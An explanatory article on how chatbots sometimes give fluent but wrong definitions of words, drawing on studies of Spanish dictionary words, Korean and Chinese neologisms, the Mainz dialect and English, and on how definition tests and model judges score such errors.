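# Confident wrong definitions from chatbots: when a model recognises a word but gives it the wrong meaning

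## How a chatbot defines a word, and what counts as a wrong definition

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical systems trained on very large collections of text. Many people now ask chatbots what a word means instead of looking it up in a dictionary. The answer is often good, but sometimes the chatbot treats the word as familiar and gives it the wrong meaning.

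The Spanish word "lavacaras", for example, means a flatterer. *How Many Words Does ChatGPT Know?* (Martínez, Merino-Gómez and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT defined it as a basin or sink, common in bathrooms, where one can wash one's face. ChatGPT also correctly derived the word from "lavar" (to wash) and "caras" (faces). Nothing in the wording would make a learner of Spanish suspicious, so a learner who later met the word in a novel would think it meant a sink and miss the insult.

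### How a model arrives at a definition

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. Common words are usually on the list as single tokens. Rare words often are not, so the tokenizer splits them into shorter pieces. For example, "lavacaras" might become "lava" and "caras", or "lav", "ac" and "aras". The splits depend largely on how often strings of letters occur in text, so they may not match the word's meaningful parts.

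From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. For a question $q$ and an answer with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probability of the whole answer is the product $\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. Suppose an answer so far reads "lavacaras is a noun for a", and the model gives "basin" a probability of 0.3 and "person" 0.1 (invented figures). "Basin" is then the more likely continuation, and once it is in the text, later tokens have to fit it, so mentions of bathrooms and personal hygiene are likely to follow. The same process produces fluent text whether the definition is right or wrong, so fluency is not evidence that a definition is correct.

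A chatbot defines a word using only its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted until the model's predictions fitted the training text. It doesn't look the word up in a dictionary, though the training text probably included dictionary entries alongside novels, forum posts and other writing. *Building another Spanish dictionary, this time with GPT-4* (2024) describes a project in which a model wrote entries for 77,093 Spanish words. The paper treats a word's meaning as the aggregate of its occurrences in the training sources. For a common word, that aggregate is large and tends to agree with the dictionary, but a rare word may have appeared only a few times or not at all.

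Many chatbots can also search the web, which lets the model predict its answer with the text of a dictionary entry in its input. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a test of Korean neologisms (words that have recently entered the language), found that web search narrowed the gap in models' knowledge of new words but did not close it.

When a model has rarely seen a word, the word's parts are the main clue left to its meaning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *KoNeoBench*, another Korean test, point out that native speakers also infer an unfamiliar word's meaning by splitting it into its source words, as with "danmato", from "dalda" (sweet) and "tomato". This method often works. In KoAGE, commercial models correctly defined 37% of institutional terms, most of which are strings of nouns that together state the meaning, but only 27% of colloquial words, half of which are blends and abbreviations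 that have lost part of their source words.

But many words mislead anyone who reads them this way. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (Bui, Mager and colleagues, 2026) records that "Aaweiderworschd", which looks as if it means "worker's sausage", is a pickled cucumber in the dialect of the German city of Mainz. *Compound interpretation is based on analogy* (2026) gives the example of the Chinese word for "careless", which consists of the characters for "horse" and "tiger". It argues that compounds are interpreted by analogy with a small set of similar ones. For "lavacaras", this analogy suggests the wrong meaning, because Spanish "lavamanos", literally "wash-hands", is a washbasin.

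It is a good guess that ChatGPT took this route, but we can't be sure. Martínez and colleagues wrote only that the meaning "seems taken" from the two parts, and we can't tell from the text of an answer how the model produced it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes the general tendency: associations within the prompt can dominate next-token prediction, so that an answer seems to fit the prompt even when it conflicts with the facts.

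### The outcomes of a definition test

A definition test compares a model's definition of a word with a reference definition, which may come from a dictionary, a glossary or a contract. For "lavacaras", "someone who flatters to gain an advantage" is right, "an insincere person" is partly right, and "a washbasin" is wrong. A reply of "I don't know this word", or a refusal to define it, counts as declining.

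The categories are less distinct than their labels suggest. The same meaning can be worded in many ways, so most large tests don't rely on matching text but use a model judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. In KoAGE, the judge sorted definitions into exact, partial and wrong. A human rater agreed with it on 81% of a sample, and on 89% when the choice was only between exact and inexact. The eight-point difference comes from disagreements over whether an inexact answer was partly right or wrong, which is the distinction that matters for counting wrong definitions.

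Other scoring schemes make the wrong ones harder to find. Lee and colleagues use a scale of ten points for meaning, fluency and factuality together, on which a well-written wrong definition may still collect something for its prose. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *CNEO-BENCH*, a test of Chinese neologisms, give each definition a one or a zero, and an empty answer gets a zero as well. KoAGE reports the share of exact definitions and counts declining as wrong. Those are reasonable ways to measure how many words a model can define. They do not measure how often it misleads, as two imaginary models show, each tested on the same 100 words:

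| Outcome (invented numbers) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Partly right | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | 28 | 4 |
| Declined | 4 | 28 |

Both models score 60%, but model A offered 96 definitions, of which 28 (29%) were wrong, while model B offered 72, of which 4 (about 6%) were wrong. The guess rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right, is 70% for A and 10% for B. If a model's published accuracy is 20%, the other 80% of its answers may therefore include partly right definitions and admissions of ignorance as well as wrong definitions.

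Research well beyond vocabulary tests also tends to group confident errors with expressed uncertainty. Kim, Gal and colleagues audited papers from five major conferences that had "hallucination", the usual term for a model's false statements, in their titles. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate such errors from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work. The distinction matters in practice because a confident wrong definition, unlike "I don't know", gives the reader no cue to check another source.

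A hedged answer falls between a confident wrong definition and declining to answer. For example, "I am not sure, but it may be a kind of basin" gives a wrong meaning with a warning. Kim, Gal and colleagues count both hedging and declining as expressed uncertainty. That seems right for the reader's sake, but a marker who compares only the meaning with the reference will record an error.

They also separate errors by whether rewording the question fixes them. If the model answers correctly after a rewording that adds no information, it had the knowledge and failed to apply it. If every version fails and the model never admits doubt, it probably lacks the knowledge or can't access it. About ten rewordings were enough to distinguish the two reliably. The difficult case for someone asking about a single unfamiliar word is a stable error, a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, because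 asking again then seems to confirm it.

### Four situations that look alike

"Lavacaras" is a real word that the chatbot defined wrongly. The dictionary has an entry for it, but the chatbot's answer matches nothing in that entry, so anyone who looks the word up will find the error.

Looking a word up in a dictionary won't catch the error when the word has a special sense and the chatbot gives the usual one. For example, a sales contract may define "delivery" as the moment goods leave the seller's warehouse. A chatbot that explains delivery as arrival at the buyer's door agrees with general dictionaries but is wrong about the contract. A meaning that one document or community gives to a word is a local definition. Slang works similarly. Zhao and colleagues list a Chinese expression for "fish farming" that now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. *When Local Definitions Are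 Missing* (2026) studies such errors using terms from Reddit and decentralised finance, and compares a model's answers to questions with and without a definition.

A chatbot can also define a word that does not exist. "Lavarrelojes" was invented for this paragraph, but it is well-formed Spanish, and its parts suggest the meaning "something that washes clocks". No reference book can confirm such a definition. The correct response is to say that the word does not seem to exist, or to decline to define it. Testers need to be careful, because a word can be real and still be missing from reference books. Of the 4,271 Korean neologisms in KoAGE, 1,317 appear in none of the lexicographers' publications that its makers consulted.

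Finally, a chatbot may define a term correctly and then misuse it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Across the models, 40% of attempts to produce an example under given constraints failed, as did 40% of attempts to edit one. When the models judged whether a ready-made example was genuine, about 27% of their answers were wrong, which the paper reports as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is equivalent to random guessing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced,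 so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The Chinese test found a narrower gap of this kind. Some slang splits a character into its components and writes them side by side. Models could describe such an expression correctly but give a paraphrase when asked to restore the original. These cases do not count as wrong definitions, but they limit what a good score on a definition test can prove.

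### Choosing the reference

A wrong definition is a meaning offered as correct that matches none of the word's senses, or distinct meanings, in the chosen reference. Whether a definition is wrong can therefore depend on which reference is chosen, even for "lavacaras". Martínez and colleagues took their words from the dictionary of the Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy, and marked the meaning "washbasin" as an error. Under *zalamero*, the website Vocabulary.com likewise lists "lavacaras" among words for people who try to please others for personal advantage. But a 2025 extract from the user-edited dictionary Wiktionary, headed *"lavacara" meaning in Spanish*, lists a feminine noun "lavacara", plural "lavacaras", used in the Andes to mean a washbasin.

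ChatGPT's answer comes close to a real regional word, but it is still poor because it mentions no region, treats the plural form as a singular and leaves out the meaning "flatterer". A marker who had only the academy's entry would call it wrong, while one who had both entries might call it partly right.

Reference definitions also contain mistakes. Bui and colleagues scanned a printed Mainz dictionary from 1966 and used a language model to extract the definitions. When one of them compared 100 extracted entries with the book, 6 had the wrong meaning. A model that defined one of those words correctly would probably be marked wrong. For recent slang, there may be no authoritative source to copy from. More than half of the entries in the Chinese test come from a community-edited encyclopedia and a list on Wikiversity, a sister project of Wikipedia. For the words that KoAGE collected automatically,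 a language model wrote the reference definitions. A mismatch with sources like these is weaker evidence that a model is wrong than a mismatch with an academy's dictionary.

The Mainz words have 1.37 meanings each on average. "Schlobb", for example, can mean a bow or a knot. Bui and colleagues ask the model for one definition and accept it if it matches any listed sense. This is fair to the model, which sees the word without a surrounding sentence, but an accepted definition can still be wrong for a reader, such as "bow" for someone who met "Schlobb" in a sentence about a knot.

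Requiring models to give every sense would create the opposite problem. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026), which had models write entries for learners' dictionaries, found that they tend to list more senses than the reference dictionary does. The marker then has to check whether each extra sense is real but missing from the dictionary, or invented. If one correct sense were enough to pass, a model could improve its score by listing many. The Mainz test prevents this by allowing only one sense.

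## Spanish dictionary words: claiming to know a word and defining it

A large dictionary can be used to count a chatbot's wrong definitions, because it has reference definitions for tens of thousands of words, but marking the answers by hand is slow. If a person needed one minute to compare each definition with the dictionary, 90,000 words would take 1,500 hours. A group of researchers, most of them at Spanish universities, tried to avoid this work by asking a chatbot whether it knew each word and counting the answers. In a later study, some of them had definitions marked by hand, but for only 100 words. Newer models have since replaced every model in both studies, so the scores are out of date. The comparison between claiming to know a word and defining it is still useful, because few other studies test the same models on both.

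### Four questions about 91,168 words

Martínez and colleagues built ChatWords, a program that sends the same questions to a chatbot for every word on a list and tallies the replies. They took their list from the Academy's dictionary and kept one form of each word, such as the infinitive of a verb, which in Spanish has about 80 forms. This left 91,168 words. They then put four yes/no questions about each word to GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the early models behind ChatGPT:

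- Do you know the meaning of the word in Spanish?
- Is it a correct word in Spanish?
- Is it a valid word in Spanish?
- Is it in the Academy's dictionary?

When asked whether it knew the meaning of each word, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes for about 80% of the words. On the other three questions, it answered no for 50% to 60% of them. It answered yes to all four questions for only 35% of the words, and no to all four for about 17.5%.

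Every word on the list came from the dictionary, so the right answer to the last three questions was always yes. One of the model's most frequent patterns was to answer yes when asked whether it knew a word's meaning and no to every other question, although a person who knows what a word means would normally accept that it exists. For a small share of words, the model gave different answers on "correct" and "valid", although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

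The estimate of the model's vocabulary therefore depends heavily on which answers count. Counting only words that received four yeses gives about 32,000, while counting all words whose meaning the model said it knew gives about 73,000. Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that an average Spanish speaker recognises about 30,000. The yes/no answers alone can't show which figure for the model is more accurate, because they include no definitions to check.

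### What five wrong meanings in a hundred imply

To check how reliable GPT-3.5 Turbo's yes answers were, Martínez and colleagues asked it whether it knew each of 100 random words from the dictionary, this time letting it answer freely. It gave a wrong meaning for five of them, including "lavacaras", which means a flatterer but which it defined as a washbasin. They considered this rate low enough to use yes/no questions for a first estimate, but warned that the estimate would probably overstate what the model knew.

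Five in a hundred sounds small, but applied to all 91,168 words it comes to about 4,560 wrong definitions. The sample was also small, so the true rate could be well above or below 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this situation, gives the range of true rates that fit a sample reasonably well:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

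Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of wrong meanings in the sample (0.05), $n$ is the number of words (100), and $z$ is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. This gives a range of about 2% to 11%, or roughly 2,000 to 10,000 words. If the researchers had checked 1,000 words and found 50 wrong, the range would have narrowed to 4% to 6.5%.

The 5% is a share of all 100 words, including those the model did not claim to know. If it claimed to know 80 of them, the same share as in the full test, then it gave a wrong meaning for 5 of those 80, or about 6%. That figure is closer to what a user would experience, since a chatbot misleads a user only when it offers a definition. It still assumes that people ask about words evenly across the dictionary. A beginner asks mostly about common words and a reader of old novels mostly about rare ones, so neither would see exactly this rate.

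A misunderstood word can also mislead people when nobody asks for a definition. Martínez and colleagues found that ChatGPT did not know "majaderito", a type of bobbin lace, and translated it as if it were "majadero", which means a fool. The mistake is understandable, because "-ito" is a common Spanish diminutive ending and "majaderito" looks like "little fool". Someone reading only the translation would not see the Spanish word, and so would have no reason to look it up.

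ChatGPT did better with "destripaterrones", a word for a farm labourer that appears in Miguel de Cervantes's seventeenth-century novel *Don Quixote*. Asked to write a sentence with the word, it declined because it did not know it. Martínez and colleagues inferred from this example that chatbots will not use words they do not know, and worried that such words would become rarer online as chatbots write more of the text there. The hand-marked study showed a few months later that other models did not hold back in this way.

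### GPT-4 on the words of Don Quixote

Martínez and colleagues also asked the four questions about the 22,632 different words in an edition of *Don Quixote*, this time including GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes more often than it had for the dictionary, as one would expect, since a novel contains most of a language's common words but only a small share of its rare ones.

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly by answering more consistently. The share of words for which the model answered yes to all four questions rose from 56.9% to 71.4%, while the share with four noes rose slightly, from 11.3% to 12.7%. Mixed answers fell by half, from 31.8% to 15.9%. The largest drop was in words whose meaning the model claimed to know but for which it answered no to the other questions. GPT-4 claimed to know the meaning of fewer words than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Martínez and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was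 more cautious and more reliable, but that its vocabulary had not grown much.

They also checked GPT-4's definitions of 100 random words by hand and found fewer wrong meanings than with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they did not publish the number. A sample this small can't establish much of an improvement. If GPT-3.5 Turbo again got five wrong, even a perfect score for GPT-4 would be only borderline evidence that it was better.

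### Twelve models and 100 words marked by hand

Five of the ChatWords researchers then joined a study in which models had to define words. Conde, González and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Conversational LLMs do not know most Spanish words*, tested twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The figures below come from the version they posted in March 2024. The journal version of that September, *Open Conversational LLMs do not know most Spanish words*, reached the same overall conclusion.

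The 100 test words were a random sample from the *Diccionario del español actual*, a dictionary of 84,000 words in use since 1950. It leaves out the obsolete words that the Academy's dictionary includes, so the test was in that respect easier than ChatWords. Each model had to define every word and, as a second task, write two sentences. The first sentence had to contain the word, and the second had to complete the meaning of the first without using the word.

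A language expert who had taught Spanish at universities for more than twenty years compared the answers with the dictionary. A definition passed if it matched at least one of the word's senses and added no wrong ones.

| Model | Right meaning (of 100) | Correct use (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 17 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 59 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50 | 25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46 | 20 |
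| Yi 34B | 45 | 16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42 | 3 |
| FLOR 6.3B | 39 | 0 |
| Bloomz 7B | 38 | 0 |
| Yi 6B | 27 | 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 4 |
| Bertin 6B | 19 | 4 |

The numbers followed by B give each model's size in billions of parameters. Larger models did better within each family. Scores rose from 42 to 50 for Llama 2, from 27 to 45 for Yi, and from 51 to 66 for Mistral, whose larger model is Mixtral. With only 100 words, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the Llama 2 result alone would be weak evidence, but the same pattern in all three families is more convincing.

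Training for Spanish did not seem to help. Bloomz, a multilingual model, and FLOR and Bertin, two models adapted to Spanish, scored below Llama 2 and Mistral models of similar size. This is surprising because Spanish made up only 0.11% of Llama 2's training text. But all three are based on models older than Llama 2 and Mistral, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Spanish training.

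The failures, from 34 words for Mixtral to 81 for Bertin, include some answers that gave no definition. Bertin, for example, sometimes gave only a word's grammatical category and number of letters. Answers could only pass or fail, so an admission of ignorance would also have failed. The failure rates are therefore upper limits on how often these models gave wrong definitions.

The scores for use are low partly because a model had to follow a fairly complicated instruction and write good Spanish, as well as understand the word. Mistral 7B defined 51 words correctly but used only 6 correctly, and some of that gap probably reflects its general ability in Spanish.

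### Common words failed too

Conde and colleagues compared each word's frequency in a collection of Spanish texts with the number of models that failed to define it. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical), was −0.47. More models tended to fail on rarer words, but frequency accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of failures ($0.47^2 \approx 0.22$).

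Eight of the twelve models failed to define "minuto" (minute), the most frequent word in the sample. Models also often gave wrong definitions of the words for tie, cent and thirty. Conde and colleagues concluded that a word's presence in the training text does not guarantee a valid definition. The marking rule may explain part of this result, because common words often have several senses, and a model that gave one sense correctly would still fail if it added a wrong one.

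The models often failed on the same words. When the words are grouped by how many models failed on them, the largest group is the words that all twelve failed on. A user who asked a second model from the list about one of those words would not have found the right meaning, though two conflicting answers might have shown that something was wrong.

### What the wrong answers looked like

Some models translated the word into English instead of defining it, and the translation was often wrong. Yi 6B translated "acelguilla", a plant, as "to adjust" or "to fit". "Ardilla" (squirrel) was translated as "rabbit".

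The models made a different kind of error with words that Spanish has borrowed. In Spanish, "speed" refers to a drug, but the models defined it only as a fast pace. "Apparat" has a political sense in Spanish, but they gave a mechanical one. These definitions would be right in the original languages, so a reader who checked an English or German dictionary might find them confirmed.

The two smaller Llama 2 models also gave word histories unprompted, most of them inaccurate. One derived "colosseum" from the Latin for "column". The "lavacaras" answer had the right word history but the wrong definition. A word history makes an answer look learned, but it is poor evidence that the definition is correct.

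Many of these answers would have made a Spanish speaker suspicious. The models switched to English mid-phrase, as in "una cola larga y bushy", and produced words that don't exist in any language, such as "cérama". Wrong definitions from a model that writes better Spanish lack these signs of error.

### Definitions that contradict the model's own sentences

Each model both defined every word and used it in a sentence, so Conde and colleagues could compare the two answers. They found frequent mismatches in every model. Bloomz 7B defined "tundidor", someone who shears cloth, as a shy person, but its sentence used the word for a type of machine. Mistral 7B defined "sagum", a Roman soldier's cloak, as long hair, and then used it for a piece of cloth.

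In both cases, the sentence was closer to the word's meaning than the definition. This may be because a model can write a sentence by reusing phrases that often surround the word in its training text, while a definition has to state what kind of thing the word refers to. The study did not test this explanation.

The mismatches suggest that users can check a definition by asking the chatbot to use the word in a sentence and comparing the two meanings. If they differ, at least one of the answers is wrong. The definition may still be wrong when they match, since a chatbot that defines "lavacaras" as a washbasin can easily write a sentence about washing in one.

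Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, later ran a more controlled study of the gap between using and defining words, with English words. They asked models at different levels of compression to write sentences containing each of 429 rare words and, separately, to define each word. Compression saves memory by storing each parameter less precisely, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers usually download compressed copies. The most compressed copies in the study used about 2.6 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16.

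At the strongest compression, some copies became unusable. Among the remaining models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the number of correct definitions fell by between 20% and 67%. Their ability to include the word in a sentence typically fell several times less. For example, a small model called Granite correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song before compression. Afterwards it replied that "dirge" was not a recognised English word, but still wrote a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". ChatGPT's refusal to use "destripaterrones" was therefore not typical of language models in general.

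Including the word was an easy test, because the instruction supplied it and any sentence that contained it passed. A high score shows only that the model could still put the word in a sentence. The loss of definitions is the stronger finding, especially because models lost the definitions of rare words more often than those of common ones. Most models with more than about 3 billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions.

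Singh and colleagues also checked whether compression harms a model less when its tokenizer has more tokens and can therefore keep more rare words whole. They found almost no correlation with the number of tokens (0.12), but a strong one with the number of parameters (0.72). Splitting a rare word may still lead a model to guess its meaning wrongly from the parts, but it does not seem to explain why compressed models lose definitions they used to have.

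Compression probably does not explain the failures in the Spanish study either. Conde and colleagues ran two of their models, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, at 4 bits per parameter. Singh and colleagues found that a widely used 4-bit format caused no significant loss of definitions in any model with at least 1 billion parameters, although they tested different models and another language.

### Why yes/no questions failed as a shortcut

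Conde and colleagues also asked the same models three yes/no questions about the same words: whether the model knew the word's meaning, whether the word existed in Spanish, and whether it was correct. In each question, they asked the model to be honest. If models reliably answered yes for words they defined correctly and no for words they didn't, a program could test a whole dictionary without anyone reading the definitions.

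Google's Gemma answered no to all three questions for every word. Its answers still agreed with the expert's marking for 80% of the words on each question, because it could define only 20 of the 100 words. The answers therefore didn't help distinguish the words it could define from those it couldn't.

A fairer test is whether a model's yes/no answers agree with the marking more often than the same answer every time would. A model that defined 20 of the 100 words correctly would get 80% agreement by always answering no, and one that defined 66 correctly would get 66% by always answering yes. The table shows the results of this test for six of the models.

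| Model | Right meanings | Agreement from the better fixed answer | "Do you know it?" | "Does it exist?" | "Is it correct?" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bertin 6B | 19 | 81% | 81% | 77% | 19% |
| Bloomz 7B | 38 | 62% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 66% | 38% | 39% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50 | 50% | 52% | 62% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 51% | 53% | 66% | 74% |

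Bertin's agreement was 81% when asked whether it knew the word and 19% when asked whether the word was correct. A model would get the same figures by answering no to every word in the first case and yes to every word in the second. Bloomz's 38% on all three questions is likewise consistent with always answering yes. These models' replies seem to have depended on the wording of the question and hardly at all on the word.

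Mixtral made the opposite error and said it did not know at least 28 words that it defined correctly. It was the best at defining words, failing on only 34 of the 100, but its answers about whether it knew them disagreed with the marking for 62. At most 34 of those disagreements could be false claims to know a word, so at least 28 were false denials.

Of the 36 results across twelve models and three questions, only 14 beat the better fixed answer, and only 3 did so by more than ten percentage points. Two of those 3 came from Mistral 7B, whose answers were somewhat informative. But nobody could have known this without the hand marking that the shortcut was supposed to replace.

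A model predicts the reply "yes" as it would any other token, and it does not have to compose a definition first and check it. A general tendency to agree or to deny can therefore outweigh what the model has learned about the particular word.

ChatWords could not detect such a tendency because its list contained only real words, so a model that answered yes to everything would have got a perfect score. Vocabulary tests for people avoid this problem by mixing in made-up words and subtracting points for accepting them. Martínez, Conde and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing vocabulary tests as a benchmark for evaluating large language models*, gave such tests to seven models that were current in October 2023. The Spanish test had 60 real words and 30 made-up ones, but the researchers removed two of the made-up words after finding them in dictionaries.

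Mistral 7B accepted all the Spanish words, real and made-up, which gives it a score of zero. It had rejected 95% of the made-up words in English, so its tendency to accept them was specific to Spanish. GPT-3.5 rejected 68% of the made-up Spanish words, while GPT-4 rejected 82% and offered interpretations of the rest. Every model recognised at least 96% of the real Spanish words, so a test with only real words would have shown little difference between the seven.

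The same study included a Spanish multiple-choice test, in which the model saw each word in a short sentence and picked its meaning from four options, so a tendency to say yes couldn't raise its score. GPT-4 got 95% right and Mistral 7B about 69%. But the right meaning was always among the options, and random guessing would score 25%, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model could define the word unaided. Even with the right meaning listed, Llama 2 70B took "ablución", a ritual washing, to mean exercise.

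### ChatGPT as the marker

If yes/no answers can't replace definitions, another way to save labour is to have a model mark the definitions. Conde and colleagues tried this with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. In one check, they gave ChatGPT the word and the model's definition and asked whether the definition was correct. In the other, they gave it the dictionary's definition and the model's and asked whether the two were equivalent.

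The dictionary entry should help because ChatGPT then only has to compare two pieces of text. Without it, ChatGPT has to rely on its own knowledge of the word and may approve a mistake that it would make itself. For example, if it would also define "lavacaras" as a washbasin, it will accept that definition.

ChatGPT agreed with the expert on an average of 70% of definitions without the entry and 78% with it across the twelve models. The improvement came entirely from the seven models that had defined at least 42 words correctly. Their average agreement rose from 71% to 85%, and the highest was 90%, for Llama 2 13B. For the five models that had defined fewer than 40 words correctly, average agreement fell from 69% to 68%.

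Conde and colleagues do not explain this difference. The weaker models often gave translations or descriptions of a word's features instead of definitions, which may be harder to compare with a dictionary entry. The question about equivalence may also have contributed to it, because a definition that gives one of several senses is acceptable under the expert's rule but not equivalent to the full entry.

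ChatGPT sometimes made the more worrying error of accepting Gemma's wrong definitions. When given the dictionary entry, it disagreed with the expert on 43 of Gemma's definitions. Only 20 of the definitions were right, so ChatGPT can have wrongly rejected at most 20 and must have wrongly accepted at least 23. Rejecting every definition would have agreed with the expert more often, 80% of the time compared with 57%.

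Conde and colleagues judged the agreement too low for testing a whole dictionary. Some of the disagreements may be the expert's mistakes, since the study doesn't report how often a second expert would have given the same marks. But the better models improved enough when they saw the reference definition that any model marking definitions should be given it.

### Later work with newer models

Several of these researchers have since used language models to rate words in place of human volunteers. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to this method, cites Brysbaert, Martínez and Reviriego on models' estimates of how familiar words and phrases are, and Conde and others on ratings of German words, including the age at which people learn them. Brysbaert and colleagues present the familiarity estimates as an additional index of language knowledge, alongside word-frequency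 counts. Such ratings don't test whether a model can define the words, since it could correctly rate a word as rare and still give it the wrong meaning.

In *Building another Spanish dictionary, this time with GPT-4*, other researchers still asked for definitions, setting out to cover 94,472 Spanish words with GPT-4 Turbo. About 17,379 words (18%) failed and stayed out of the finished dictionary. The number of failures doesn't measure how many of the published entries are wrong.

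*Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025) compared models on dictionary words in Spanish, German, French and Portuguese. Large language models generally wrote better definitions than smaller models trained on dictionary data. But the large models were unstable and sometimes answered in the wrong language, much as the twelve open-weight models had. Showing the models examples or training them further did not significantly improve the definitions.

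For regional words, results also depend on the question format. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, tested whether models know which words people use in which country, covering 934 items with both yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On the multiple-choice questions, every model scored lowest for Chile, and nine scored highest for Spain. Yes/no scores generally tracked how much digital text a country produces, while multiple-choice scores tracked how far its vocabulary differs from Spain's. The two formats therefore seem to measure partly different things.

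Kawasaki's test covers where people use a word, not what it means, but a word's meaning can vary by region. A chatbot with a poor grasp of regional usage can't tell a reader in Madrid that the sense it offers, such as the Andean washbasin, is used on another continent.

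## English and the dialect of Mainz: the same models on two vocabularies

The models in the Spanish tests failed to define many Spanish words, even though people have put an enormous amount of Spanish text online. Bui and colleagues had twelve open-weight models define words from the dialect of Mainz, which people seldom write down, and then define English words. On average, the models defined 86.89% of the English words correctly, but only 4.24% of the dialect words.

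French and Yiddish have influenced the Mainz dialect, which its speakers call Meenzerisch. It is losing native speakers, although national television still broadcasts carnival speeches in it once a year. The researchers took 2,351 words from the 1966 dictionary they had scanned. They set aside 250 as examples to show to a model and 250 for trying out settings, which left 1,851 for the test.

### One procedure, two vocabularies

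The researchers gave the model a word and asked for one short definition, in standard German, of the word as used in the Mainz dialect. A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, then compared the answer with the dictionary's definition and replied "same" or "different". For the English test, the researchers replaced mentions of German and the dialect with "English" and otherwise kept the procedure the same.

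The researchers sampled 2,000 words from an English dictionary dataset. The published English percentages can't be shares of 2,000, but all twelve match shares of 999, so the scores may cover only about half the sample. The gap between English and the Mainz dialect is so wide that this hardly matters.

| Model | Mainz dialect | English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.27% | 91.69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.51% | 90.49% |
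| Phi-4 14B | 5.40% | 90.59% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.35% | 90.19% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.97% | 89.89% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.92% | 91.19% |
| Leo-HessianAI 70B | 4.81% | 81.88% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 3.84% | 90.39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.08% | 83.78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.55% | 85.29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.38% | 80.08% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.84% | 77.18% |

The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, defined 116 of the 1,851 dialect words correctly, and the worst, Qwen 3 4B, defined 34. Larger models did somewhat better on average. The four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters averaged 2.5% correct definitions, the four with 14 to 32 billion averaged 4.9%, and the four with 70 billion or more averaged 5.3%. The largest models' average was about twice that of the smallest, but only about three percentage points higher. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, beat three of the four largest.

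Leo-HessianAI had the lowest dialect score of the four largest models, even though it is a version of Llama 2 with further training on German text. It also had the lowest English score of the four, so its older base model may be the reason. GPT-OSS 120B might also have been expected to do better, because it writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. But reasoning is little help when the meaning can't be worked out from the word's form and isn't stored in the model's parameters.

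Someone who judges Gemma 3 27B by its English definitions would probably trust it too much on Mainz words. About nine in ten of its English definitions were right, compared with about one in eighteen of its definitions of Mainz words.

### How much text a language has

If a word makes up a fraction $f$ of a language's running text and the training collection contains $N$ words of that language, the word will appear in it about $fN$ times. A word that occurs once in every ten million words (an invented figure) would appear about 100,000 times in a trillion words of English. In a million words of written dialect, a word that rare would appear 0.1 times on average, so there would be roughly a 90% chance of it being missing from the training text.

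In Mainz University's *Artificial intelligence struggles to understand the Mainz dialect* (2026), the researchers suggest that one reason for the low scores is the lack of written text, since people mostly speak dialects and rarely write them. According to the same statement, no machine-readable dictionary of this kind existed for the dialect before the study. The models are therefore unlikely to have seen many of the definitions, whereas English dictionaries are easy to find online.

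Even a national language may have little text. *Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Arabov, Pirzoda and Sultonov, 2026) proposes an electronic dictionary of Tajik, the state language of Tajikistan. The largest open collection of Tajik text it lists has 168.5 million words, and the invented word above would occur about 17 times in it.

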